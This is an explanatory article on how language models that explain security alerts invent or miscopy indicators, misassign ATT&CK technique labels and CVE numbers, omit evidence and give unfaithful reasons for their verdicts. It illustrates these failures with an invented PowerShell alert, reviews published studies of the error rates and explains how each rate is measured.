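# Fabricated indicators, wrong technique labels and unfaithful reasons in language-model explanations of security alerts

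## What an alert explanation contains and how each part can be wrong

A security alert is a notice from monitoring software that something on a computer or network resembles an attack. The software may be a firewall, a system that inspects network traffic, or a program on a laptop that records which other programs start. In a large organisation, a team called the security operations centre (SOC) reviews the alerts. Junior analysts first decide whether an alert points to a real incident or is a false positive, meaning that harmless activity set it off, and they pass the serious cases to senior colleagues. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes teams that fall behind because the data arrive faster than people can read them and so many of the alerts are false.

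A security alert usually contains only a rule name, a machine, a time and perhaps a line of command text, so somebody has to work out what happened. Language models now do part of that work by writing a short explanation of what the activity was and why it is or is not malicious. These explanations read well, which makes their errors hard to spot. An explanation may cite an address that appears in no log, and the reason it gives for its verdict may not have influenced that verdict.

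### What analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct record of what analysts want from a model. It examines 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks, sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. Commands were the largest subject, at 31% of queries; typically an analyst pasted one in and asked what it did. Analysts wanted help with wording in another 22%, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Analysts asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

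So the analysts made the decisions themselves and used GPT-4 to understand what they were deciding about. An error in the explanation could still do harm, because an analyst who relies on a wrong account of a command will probably misjudge it. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's own systems in this set-up, so anything in an answer beyond the pasted text came from its training.

The study covers volunteers in one SOC who used a model that is now old, and one enthusiast sent roughly 600 of the queries. Singh and colleagues did not measure how often the answers were right, but they noticed that one analyst stopped using the tool after two wrong answers in a row.

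*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from later interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Many wanted reasons and sources alongside any assessment so that they could verify it. One security engineer pointed out that a model can supply sound reasoning for a wrong answer, in which case the explanation increases trust in an answer that should have been checked.

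### From evidence to explanation

Evidence here means everything about the case that the model receives. It can include the alert's fields, logs, program code, or a sandbox report, which records what a file did when it ran in an isolated machine. It can also include documents or records that software fetches and adds to the model's input before the model answers, a step called retrieval. The prompt combines this evidence with instructions, and the model returns a verdict, such as "malicious" or "benign", and an explanation.

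Five sorts of content turn up in the explanation, and each needs a different check.

An indicator of compromise (indicator for short) is a concrete trace of an intrusion, such as an IP address, domain, file hash or registry key. It should appear in the evidence or be decoded from something in it.

A CVE number identifies one known software vulnerability in a public catalogue and has the form CVE-year-number. To be correct in an explanation, the number must exist in the catalogue and refer to the vulnerability involved in the alert.

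Technique labels come from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A tactic is the attacker's goal, a technique is the method, and a sub-technique is a specific variant of the method. Each technique has a number and a name, and a model can match them incorrectly. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) gives the example of a model that returned T1556.004 with the name "Bypass User Account Control", but that number belongs to Network Device Authentication.

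The described behaviour is an account of what happened, such as one process starting another or a script deleting the backups. Logs or code can confirm it. The stated reason is a claim about what determined the model's verdict, which no log from the attacked machine can show.

### Five kinds of failure

A value, identifier or behaviour is fabricated if the model made it up, meaning it is absent from the evidence, or from the catalogue if it is a catalogue identifier. Readers can't recognise a fabrication by its tone. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of such errors, notes that invented CVE numbers are presented as confidently as genuine analysis.

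A statement can also be unsupported, meaning that the evidence does not warrant it, even when the things it names are real. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. Large encrypted transfers did leave the network at night, but the model only inferred the theft, and it had received no information about the company's routine that would have corrected this.

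In a copying error, the model takes a value from the evidence but changes a character or swaps two digits. A firewall rule that uses a miscopied IP address can block an unrelated server. Copying errors can be hard to tell from fabrication, because an address that differs from the true one in three of its four numbers could be either.

An explanation can omit indicators even when every sentence in it is correct. In *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), models that extracted indicators from sandbox reports found between 363 and 461 of 1,472. They returned about 10 per report, while the reference list had about 33. Some of these omissions are harmless, because many of the listed items were nearly identical file paths that a single behaviour had produced.

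Finally, a stated reason can be true of the case without being the reason for the verdict. An explanation is faithful when its stated reasons are the ones that determined the verdict. The facts in an unfaithful explanation may all match the logs, so checking them might not reveal the problem.

### One alert, six sentences

An invented example shows how these failures can appear together. On a workstation named FIN-14, Microsoft Word starts PowerShell, the command shell and scripting language built into Windows. PowerShell runs in a hidden window with a command in Base64, a reversible encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. An alert fires with its severity field set to "high".

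The model receives the alert and two Windows records. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse of PowerShell for Arbitrary Execution* (2025) lists both among the log sources for detecting this kind of activity. One is the process-creation record, event 1 in the monitoring tool Sysmon, which contains the command line and the parent program. The other is PowerShell event 4104, which contains the decoded text of the script. According to that text, the script downloads a program from 203.0.113.45, or from 198.51.100.27 if the first address fails, and saves it as `C:\Users\Public\update23.exe`.

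The model returns the verdict "malicious" and these six sentences:

| Sentence in the explanation | Classification | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| On FIN-14, PowerShell ran an encoded command in a hidden window, which is ATT&CK sub-technique T1059.001. | Correct | Sysmon event 1, and the ATT&CK entry for the label |
| The command saves a downloaded program as `C:\Users\Public\update32.exe`. | Copied wrongly: the file is `update23.exe` | PowerShell event 4104 |
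| It fetches the program from 203.0.113.45. | True, with an omission: the fallback address is missing | PowerShell event 4104, read to the end |
| The attacker got in through CVE-2017-11882, a flaw in Microsoft Office. | Real but unsupported | The CVE catalogue for the flaw's existence; Sysmon event 1, and a sandbox report on the Word document, for its use here |
| Once running, the program adds itself to the registry so that it starts at every logon. | Fabricated | Registry-change records from FIN-14, or a sandbox report on the program |
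| The activity is malicious because Word launched PowerShell. | True, but not the reason for the verdict | No log; only further runs of the model with altered input |

The label in the opening sentence is correct. MITRE ATT&CK's *Command and Scripting Interpreter* (2020) lists PowerShell as T1059.001, under the Execution tactic, and mentions its use to download and run programs.

A hurried reader is most likely to miss the error in the CVE sentence, because the number is genuine and the product is right. A tool that looked the number up in the catalogue would also accept the sentence. But the flaw is in Equation Editor, an Office component that runs as its own process, so a program launched through it would normally have Equation Editor as its parent. In Sysmon event 1, the parent is Word, which fits a macro in the document better.

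Nothing in the evidence shows that the downloaded program ever ran, so the claim about the registry change is unsupported. A sandbox might later find exactly that change, since plenty of malware makes one. The claim would then be a lucky guess, but it would still be fabricated because nothing the model was given supported it.

Showing how the last sentence could be wrong takes an extra assumption. Suppose the SOC removes Word from the input and the verdict stays "malicious". It then restores Word, changes the severity field from "high" to "low", and gets "benign". The verdict depended on the severity field. Real tests of faithfulness are more elaborate, but many of them also change part of the input and check whether the output changes.

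### Why models fabricate

Hallucination is the general term for a plausible falsehood from a language model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of a model's development.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues show that this produces errors even if every document in the collection is true. Their argument turns the model into a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then prove that, roughly,

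rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in telling valid statements from invalid ones.

The exact bound subtracts two correction terms, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated. A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling has patterns, but birthdays have no pattern to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A CVE number seems much more like a birthday than like spelling, because its digits can't be worked out from the flaw it identifies.

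Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so guessing beats "I don't know" however small *p* is. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold *t*, deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, and telling the model about the deduction. The expected score of a guess is then *p* − (1 − *p*)·*t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *t*. At *t* = 0.9, the deduction is nine points.

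*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this effect from published scores. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. Retrieval reduces the problem but doesn't remove the incentive, because accuracy scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

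Software that passes a model's answer to a firewall or ticketing system usually requires fixed fields, which can also push the model to invent a value, such as a source address, when it has not found one. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026), models had to extract IP addresses from disguised code, and they returned the private address 192.168.17.101, which was not in the code, 206 times. In *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026) required a structured list of indicators from malicious scripts and found that smaller models often filled it with the example values from the prompt. In both studies, the models made these errors where they could not decode the real value, so the required format is at most part of the cause.

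### What an error rate counts

Three measures recur in this literature. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct, recall is the share of correct items that are reported, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The explanation of the FIN-14 alert contains two indicators, an address and a file path, and only the address is correct, so precision is 1/2. The evidence contains three indicators, two addresses and a path, so recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.4. Fabrication and miscopying lower precision, while omission lowers recall.

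Precision alone can make a model that often returns nothing look better than it is. Kim and colleagues measured nearly equal precision for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra (68.6%) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.9%), but a quarter of the Gemini model's outputs were unusable, compared with under 1% of the OpenAI model's. They scored unusable outputs as empty answers, which cannot contain a wrong indicator. The failures do reduce recall, which was 56.4% for the Gemini model and 62.4% for the OpenAI model.

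An "error rate" or "hallucination rate" has the same weakness, and it is worse because the denominator is often unstated. The same six sentences can reasonably be split into 14 atomic claims, which are statements that one can check separately. Three of these claims fail when checked against the evidence, namely the file name, the way in and the registry change. The error rate is therefore 21% per claim, 50% per sentence and 100% per explanation. If only fabrication counts, the rate per claim drops to 7%. None of these figures includes the missing fallback address or the unfaithful reason.

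Published rates differ in what they count as an error and in how they treat repeated errors. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026), a study of models that write detection rules for network traffic, counts a rule as hallucinated if it contains an IP address absent from the input or refers to a vulnerability or exploit unrelated to the input. The rate was 2.81%, rising to 12.91% when the input also included exploit code. Because the study counts whole rules, a single stray address is enough to make a rule hallucinated, while a rule that misdescribes the attack but contains no stray identifiers passes. Repeated errors can also dominate a count. The address 192.168.17.101 appeared 206 times and made up over 95% of the false positives in the study, but a count of distinct values would have included it only once.

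## Invented and miscopied addresses, hashes and domains

A wrong indicator in an explanation can be a fabrication, a copying error, or a real but harmless value that the model copies correctly and calls malicious. On FIN-14, a model would make such an error of selection if it listed the hash of PowerShell, a part of Windows that the attacker merely used.

Searching the evidence for each reported value catches most invented and miscopied values, but not harmless ones reported as indicators, because those do appear in the evidence. Published error counts often combine all three types, so it helps to check which ones a study counted.

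### Invented addresses in disguised code

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, the test that produced 192.168.17.101 so often, started from 336 harmless JavaScript programs in a public collection of algorithms. The researchers planted an IP address in each program and made 12 further versions, one for each level of concealment. The first four levels use Base64, meaningless variable names, useless extra code and a scrambled program structure. The other eight encrypt the address with either XOR, which simply combines each byte with a key, or AES-256, a strong modern cipher. The key and the decryption routine are always in the program, so an analyst could recover the address by running or tracing the code.

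The prompt asked whether the code contained an IP address. The model could answer YES, NO or DON'T KNOW, and had to give the address if it answered YES. Every program contained an address, so YES was always correct. Without encryption, four of the five models found an address in all or nearly all of the programs. The fifth, Cohere's small Command-R7B, found none once the program structure was scrambled. With encryption, detection fell to almost zero for all five models, and it fell as far with XOR as with AES. A few lines of ordinary code can undo XOR when the key is visible, so the strength of the cipher can't have been the obstacle. The models did not carry out the decryption steps written in the program.

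| Model | YES answers, share of queries | Wrong values, share of queries | Wrong values, share of YES answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.5% | 0.11% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 38.6% | 0.23% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.5% | 4.8% | 12.3% |
| Grok-2 | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Command-R7B | 22.8% | 0% | 0% |

The study's hallucination rates, from 0 to 4.8%, are shares of all queries, but most queries ended in NO, which cannot contain a wrong address. An analyst who has just received an address needs to know the share of YES answers that were wrong. For Gemini, that share is 4.8/38.5, or about 12%.

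Command-R7B avoided errors partly by answering DON'T KNOW 625 times. Gemini and Grok-2 never gave that answer, yet Grok-2 returned no wrong addresses, so the lack of DON'T KNOW answers can't fully explain Gemini's errors.

The address 192.168.17.101 accounts for 206 of the 225 wrong values in the study's list, or 92%, slightly below the paper's figure of "over 95%". At least 190 of the 206 must have come from Gemini, because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet returned only about 15 wrong values between them. Addresses that begin with 192.168 belong to internal networks, so a firewall that blocked this one automatically might cut off one of the organisation's own machines.

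According to the paper, a model that cannot decode the hidden address gives a private address as a plausible default. The totals fit this explanation badly if the default is supposed to replace encrypted addresses. Gemini answered YES about 1,678 times, and according to the results for each level, it answered YES to all 1,680 queries about unencrypted code (five versions of each of 336 programs). That leaves hardly any YES answers for the encrypted versions, so nearly all of its wrong addresses must have come from unencrypted ones. Most of those had the address in Base64. Gemini may have decoded it incorrectly and produced something close to the real address, which would make most of these "hallucinations" closer to copying errors than to inventions.

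The planted addresses could also explain the repetition. If many programs contained the same address, one consistent decoding mistake would produce the same wrong answer each time. The prompt is another possible cause, because it included an example of the required output format, and smaller models in the test by Kim and colleagues copied such examples. However, all five models saw the same prompt, and only Gemini returned the address in large numbers. The error counts alone aren't enough to identify the cause. That would require comparing 192.168.17.101 with the format example and with the addresses planted in the programs.

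A few of the remaining entries look like other kinds of error. Two are web domains, Wikipedia's and one at the University of Auckland. The paper attributes them to training data, but the models may have copied them from the program, since algorithm code often has links to such sites in its comments. Four more are remarks such as "N/A" and "Encrypted data", which are clearly not addresses.

All five models date from about 2024, and newer ones do better on hidden values. Kim and colleagues tested models on 634 real malicious scripts in JavaScript, PowerShell and VBScript, an older Windows scripting language. Two security experts worked out which URLs, domains, IP addresses and file paths could be determined from each script without running it. They also recorded how hard each was to recover. Some were written out in full, some needed a standard decoding step, and some had to be assembled by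 following logic specific to that script.

The leading commercial models recovered up to 91.7% of the indicators that were written out and 31% to 46% of those that required following the script's logic. The hardest group includes more than encryption, so these figures are not directly comparable with the near-zero results on encrypted JavaScript. Still, recent models can evidently follow some of the program logic that hides a value. The best model's F1 was only 65.4%, and longer scripts made incomplete or unusable answers more likely.

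The leading models also made different errors. Smaller models often returned example values from the prompt, while the leading models more often reconstructed something in the script incorrectly. An analyst can trace such an error back to a line of code, but a nearly correct address is harder to recognise as wrong than an example value that appears in every answer.

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, by giving it ordinary text-decoding programs and training it on the task. The programs mainly helped with values written out in the script, and the training mainly helped with standard encodings. Together they raised precision from 31% to 48%, so more than half of the indicators the model reported were still wrong.

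### Foreign addresses in detection rules

The detection-rule study, *Beyond the Syntax*, found that additional evidence can lead to more invented values. Its software gave a model a list of the devices on a network and their known vulnerabilities, and asked it to write rules for Snort, an open-source program that inspects network traffic. A Snort rule starts with a header that specifies which addresses and ports to watch, and then describes the traffic that should raise an alert. In some runs the model also received proof-of-concept exploits, short programs that demonstrate an attack on a particular vulnerability. The researchers ran 27 open-weight models 30 times each on every test network.

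Including the exploits raised the share of hallucinated rules from 2.81% to 12.91%. Most of the fabricated content was IP addresses, and a smaller part was unrelated vulnerabilities. However, including the exploits also raised the average share of rules that Snort accepted as valid from about 67% to 75%.

The paper suggests several causes. One is the length of the input, which grew from roughly 7,500 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) to more than 58,000 and included several vulnerabilities and exploits that the model had to keep apart. Another is that exploit code contains sample addresses and ports, which the model may copy into the rule without adapting them to the network. The exploits may also lead the model to write more specific rules than it can get right.

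The last of these fits the paper's other results. On one of the test networks without exploits, most rule headers accepted traffic from "any" source, and 57% left the destination address unspecified or dependent on the network. A rule that covers every address has no specific address to get wrong, so part of the low 2.81% probably reflects vague rules. The experts who reviewed a sample of the rules complained about this vagueness because it would cause false alarms.

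The explanation about sample addresses is harder to reconcile with the study's definition of fabrication as a value absent from the input, because the exploit code is part of the input. An address from that code can count as fabricated only if the researchers compared the rules with the network's own addresses and ignored those in the exploits. In that case, some of the 12.91% are real values in the wrong place, and a search of the full input would find them.

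The paper also proposes that models memorised published Snort rules during training and reproduce addresses from them. Published rules contain more addresses than CVE numbers, which would explain why most of the errors involve addresses. Memorisation explains the increase less well, because the models had the same training in both conditions. Perhaps the pressure to be specific makes them reproduce memorised addresses more often. Replacing the sample addresses in the exploits, or adding the same amount of irrelevant text instead, would help separate these explanations.

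### Values altered in copying

Reformatting a list of indicators requires no decoding or judgement, so it directly tests how accurately a model copies. In *Trust But Verify*, Peterson (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o convert 200 indicators to STIX, a standard format that security software uses to exchange threat information. The indicators were IP addresses, URLs and MD5 hashes, which are 32-character fingerprints of files.

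Every output was valid STIX and would have passed a check of the format alone, but the values inside were often missing or wrong. Gemini was more accurate overall, though both models frequently left out or altered hashes. The errors were inconsistent, which makes them hard to correct with a fixed rule.

Language models probably reproduce hashes least accurately because the earlier characters give no clue to the next one, so the model has to copy each character from the input. A URL usually contains words and a familiar ending such as ".com", so a model's knowledge of ordinary text helps it produce the next character.

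Longer strings are harder to copy without error. If a model copied each character correctly 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would correctly reproduce 98.8% of 12-digit IP addresses, 96.8% of 32-character MD5 hashes, and 93.8% of 64-character SHA-256 hashes. These numbers are only illustrative, because real models work with tokens and split hashes into irregular fragments. Models may also omit items from a list because long strings of letters and digits look alike, which makes it easy to lose their place.

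Length also makes URLs harder to reproduce correctly, though the evidence is less clear. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier test on scripts from one campaign of the Emotet malware, in which the best model got 88.8% of the domains right but only 69.6% of the URLs. A URL contains a domain and usually a path after it, and an error anywhere makes the whole URL wrong. The models had to decode these scripts as well as copy from them, so copying errors explain only part of the difference.

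An altered hash is also unlikely to be noticed. If a company blocks a wrong IP address that belongs to a working server, somebody will complain. But a hash with one wrong character almost certainly matches no file, so a search for it across the company's computers finds nothing, and the analyst may conclude that the malware has not spread.

Newer models seem to copy more reliably. In one of the experiments in *A SoK for SoCs*, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight GLM 5.2 each wrote STIX files from an analyst's findings on four intrusions. The test was small, but every file contained all the indicators supplied, whereas Peterson had found missing hashes a year earlier.

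The files did contain errors in how the models connected the values. The models had to link each recovered hash to the program it identified, and each program to the attack technique it served. Claude Opus 4.8 found 34 of the 38 correct links and added 14 wrong ones, while the other two models found all 38 and added 29 and 35 wrong ones. In some cases a model also linked one program's hash to other programs, so the hash was copied correctly from the evidence but the statement about it was false.

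### Harmless values reported as malicious

An alert or a sandbox report contains many values that are unrelated to the attacker. Windows opens files, updates its registry and contacts Microsoft's servers while the malware runs, and the record includes all of this. A model that explains the case has to select the relevant values.

The main experiment on indicators in *A SoK for SoCs* measures that decision. The researchers ran 49 malware samples from different families in a security vendor's sandbox, which produced one report per sample. They used four reports to refine the prompts and kept the other 45 for testing. The vendor's software automatically marked likely indicators. Two analysts then independently labelled the indicators using these marks and the reports, and settled disagreements by discussion. This gave 1,472 indicators, consisting of files, registry keys, network values and mutexes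 (named markers that malware often uses to avoid running twice on one machine).

The same three models received each report three times, and the researchers counted a value only if it appeared in at least two of the three answers. They compared the models with two simple rules like those existing sandbox tools apply. One reports everything in the record, and the other only what the sample created or modified.

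| Approach | Values reported | Wrong values | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: everything recorded | 16,491 | 15,019 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Rule: created or modified by the sample | 3,587 | 2,115 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 470 | 105 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 508 | 145 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| GLM 5.2 | 912 | 451 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

The models were much more selective than the rules. About one in five of the values from Claude Opus 4.8 were wrong, as were about half of those from GLM 5.2. But every model missed at least two thirds of the labelled indicators, while neither rule missed any.

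The better approach depends on how much harm each kind of error does. F1 weights precision and recall equally, and the rule for created or modified items scores higher on it, at 0.58 against 0.37 to 0.39 for the models. The paper reports precision instead, on the grounds that organisations use shared indicators as blocklists. A harmless value then causes false alarms for everyone who receives the list, whereas a missed indicator loses one chance of detection. Claude Opus 4.8 reported 2,010 fewer wrong values than the rule and missed 1,107 more right ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong value does more than about 0.55 times as much harm as a missed one. That seems a safe assumption for a blocklist, but it is less safe for an analyst who has to clean an infected computer and needs to know everything the malware changed.

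Most of the models' errors here are misjudgements of real values. According to the paper, the models judged values by appearance, reporting those that looked malicious and missing ordinary-looking ones, such as files in legitimate software's folders that the malware had modified. To recognise those files, a model would have to trace each one back to the process that changed it, across a record of thousands of events. The models did better on files, with an average precision of 0.80, so a disproportionate share of the wrong values must have been registry keys, mutexes and network values.

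The design also filters out many inventions and copying errors. A model will rarely miscopy a hash the same way twice, so requiring two matching answers removes most such errors. An error that the model repeats, such as 192.168.17.101, would not be removed. The published counts don't separate false positives that were in the sandbox report from those that were not, so a few of the wrong values may still be inventions. The matching requirement probably also lowers recall, because it discards correct values that a model found only once.

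The choice is easier in a written report, which usually makes clear whose server an address belongs to, than in a sandbox record, which lists the address among thousands of other events. In another experiment, the researchers inserted 92 identifying details of an invented victim, including names, machine names and internal addresses, into four published incident reports. They asked the models to remove whatever would reveal the victim and keep the information about the attacker. When told to prioritize privacy, Claude Opus 4.8 removed all 92 details and one value it should have kept. GPT-5.5 removed 91 of the details and 50 values that identified nobody.

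Written reports do not remove the problem, because they also contain harmless domains, addresses and URLs that are unrelated to the threat but look just like the malicious ones (*Revealing the True Indicators*, 2025). In *Proactively Detecting Threats*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) tested six models on 479 web pages from threat-report sites, containing 2,658 addresses and domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro found every malicious value and had a precision of 0.958, but its specificity was 0.788, meaning that it reported about one in five harmless values as malicious.

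Both figures can be true because the malicious values on those pages outnumbered the harmless ones by about five to one. The sandbox reports contain about ten other values for every indicator. A model with the same recall and specificity would report all 1,472 indicators there, along with nearly 3,200 harmless values, and its precision would fall to 0.32. High precision on published threat reports therefore gives little idea of how many harmless values a model will report from raw logs.

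## Nonexistent and misassigned vulnerability numbers

An IP address in an explanation should come from the evidence, but a CVE number often can't, because logs record what a program did and rarely show which flaw allowed it. The model then has to supply the number from its training or from retrieved documents.

### How a flaw gets its number

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) allow several kinds of organisation to issue CVE numbers. Many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products, and others are open-source projects, security researchers or national response teams. Each has a defined scope, and the organisation whose scope best fits a flaw gets the first chance to number it. MITRE runs the programme's secretariat and also issues numbers.

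An issuer can hold a pool of numbers before it has any flaws to assign them to. The catalogue lists these as RESERVED, and according to jericho.blog's *The Rundown* (2021), any still unused should change to REJECT the following year. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says issuers also reject reports that prove unsuitable or are withdrawn by the reporter. A number can therefore exist without a public description, or stay in the catalogue after its issuer has rejected the report.

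CVE numbers are easy to imitate. They contain a year followed by at least four digits, with no check digit like the one that exposes a mistyped credit card number. The digits don't indicate the product or the type of flaw. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, found that the number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026, so a made-up 2026 number is probably more likely to match a real entry.

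A model can produce a vulnerability number that nobody has issued, a real number that belongs to another flaw, or the correct number with a false description. A lookup that only checks whether the number exists will miss the last two errors. *VulReaD* (2026) gives an example from R2Vul, a model that explains vulnerabilities in code. R2Vul correctly judged that a function with a memory leak was vulnerable, but its explanation described a different memory error and cited an unrelated CVE number. Unrelated numbers also appeared in the detection rules in *Beyond the Syntax*, though less often than wrong addresses.

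### Believable advisories for numbers that don't exist

Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, tested whether ChatGPT could tell real CVE numbers from false ones. They drew 100 real numbers at random from GitHub's public security advisories and used a script to generate 100 false ones, keeping only numbers absent from the NVD. They gave ChatGPT each number and asked for an advisory with a title, affected product, severity, weakness type, date and description.

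A single evaluator rated 96% of the advisories for real vulnerability numbers and 97% of those for false ones as "reliable", meaning only that a reader could believe them. An advisory failed if it contradicted itself, for example by giving a publication year that didn't match the vulnerability number.

The evaluator also compared the advisories for the 100 real numbers with the originals. The description was totally different in 95 cases, quite different in three and somewhat different in two. ChatGPT was evidently inventing flaws for the real numbers as well as the false ones. Kalai and colleagues' birthday argument predicts this for any entry a model hasn't memorised.

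When the researchers asked ChatGPT directly whether each of the 100 false numbers was real or fake, it flagged none as fake. They report no matching test on the real numbers, but since ChatGPT accepted every false number, its acceptance of a number is not evidence that the number is real.

The prompt for the advisories required fixed fields and no other text, which probably made invention more likely. A few of the "fake" numbers may have been reserved numbers, which have no NVD entry yet. That would hardly change the result, because ChatGPT couldn't have known what they referred to.

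Abdullah and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, giving ChatGPT the 100 real advisories and asking for their CVE numbers. It got 94 right, though it could describe almost none of the same flaws from their numbers. An advisory contains more clues than a number, such as the product and version, which may explain the difference, but ChatGPT may also have copied the numbers. The sample advisory in the paper has the CVE number in its first line, and the paper mentions no step that removed it. If the numbers were left in, the 6% error rate measures only copying errors. The paper's abstract calls the six wrong numbers fake, but the researchers counted any mismatch as an error, so some may be real numbers for other flaws.

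ChatGPT did much worse with advisories that it had written itself. When given its own advisories for the real numbers, it recovered the original number once in 100 attempts. When given its advisories for the false numbers, it returned a real number in 10% of cases, attaching that number to an invented flaw.

The study covers one product between April and June 2024, and the percentages shouldn't be read as rates for language models in general.

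### Answers built on the wrong record

Retrieval can supply the information that a vulnerability number lacks, if it finds the right record. Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025), in *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, examined what happens when it doesn't. They asked three open-weight models how an attacker could exploit each of 500 serious vulnerabilities, 50 from each year between 2016 and 2025. The models received the correct NVD description, a general definition of a CVE, the description of a different CVE, or nothing.

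Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, described CVE-2024-5756 correctly only when given the correct record. The real flaw is in a WordPress plugin for e-mail newsletters and lets an attacker insert commands into database queries. With no record, Gemma described an attack on VMware ESXi, software for running virtual machines. The general definition made no difference. With the wrong record, it described a malicious link that tricks a WordPress administrator into triggering actions in a different plugin.

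Fayyazi and colleagues measured this across all 500 vulnerabilities using the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent each token inside the model. For each token in the answer, they checked whether its vector was a combination of the vectors in the question. They then added the retrieved record and counted a token as coming from the record if its vector became such a combination only then. The share of these tokens was nearly the same with the wrong record as with the right one, which suggests that the models relied on both equally.

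The vectors come from the model's input layer, where they reflect little more than each token's identity and position. The measure is therefore close to a test of shared wording, and it doesn't count wrong answers. The models also had little chance of noticing the mismatch, because the researchers supplied only the description field, and descriptions like the one for CVE-2024-5756 don't contain the CVE number. Keeping the number with the record would at least let a model compare it with the question.

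When Fayyazi and colleagues asked ChatGPT's web search about a nonexistent vulnerability number, such as CVE-2027-30066, it often retrieved entries from other years that ended in the same digits. Consecutive numbers cause similar errors because they often belong to related flaws with similar descriptions.

*Tug-of-War within A Decade* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the search method affects models' answers about CVE entries that had changed since publication. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.32 out of 1 for correctness without retrieval and 0.28 with basic retrieval, which found almost none of the relevant text. Its answers also scored close to zero for relevance, so it may often have declined to answer instead of describing the wrong flaw. An improved retrieval method raised correctness to 0.83. It was designed to keep each record in one piece, labelled each record with its CVE number,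 and gave most weight to keyword matches. The paper's introduction reports a smaller gain, from 0.49 to 0.76, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

*Adapting Large Language Models to Emerging Cybersecurity using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, in which software recognises a CVE number in the question and favours documents that contain exactly that number. This works well when the user supplies the right number. If the model guessed the number itself, an exact search may fetch the record of an unrelated flaw. The resulting error is harder to catch than an invented description, because the product, versions and method of attack all match a real entry.

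### Invented details despite the right sources

Models also add false details when given the correct text. Han, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-constrained Synthesis of Inconsistent Key Aspects in Textual Vulnerability Descriptions*, gave five models the entries for 100 CVE numbers from up to four public databases and had them merge each number's entries into a description with five parts. A part counted as fabricated if it contained any invented detail, judged against official records.

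With a simple prompt, the models fabricated between 9% and 25% of the parts, depending on the model and the part. Han and colleagues then added templates for each part and a score for how much distinct information the source sentences contained. This lowered the range to between 5% and 15%. The results for GPT-4 were among the best:

| Part of the description | Average length in the databases | Fabricated, simple prompt | Fabricated, with constraints |
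|---|---|---|---|
| How the attack proceeds | 13.6 words | 12% | 6% |
| Impact | 9.7 words | 15% | 9% |
| Root cause | 8.4 words | 18% | 10% |
| Type of vulnerability | 5.1 words | 11% | 6% |
| Type of attacker | 3.8 words | 9% | 5% |

With the simple prompt, the two shortest parts had the lowest rates in all five models. That is partly a result of the scoring, because a longer passage has more details that could be wrong. Length doesn't explain why the root cause had the highest rate in four of the five models. In a larger sample, all four databases lacked a root cause for 23% of entries, so the prompt sometimes required information the sources didn't contain. The type of attacker was missing almost as often, but a guess such as "remote attacker" has a good chance of being right.

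These rates are for single parts, and the rate for whole descriptions is higher. If GPT-4's errors were independent, about half of its descriptions would contain at least one fabricated part with the simple prompt, and about 31% would with the constraints. If the errors cluster in the same entries, the figure for the simple prompt could be as low as 18%.

### False entries in the catalogue and newer models

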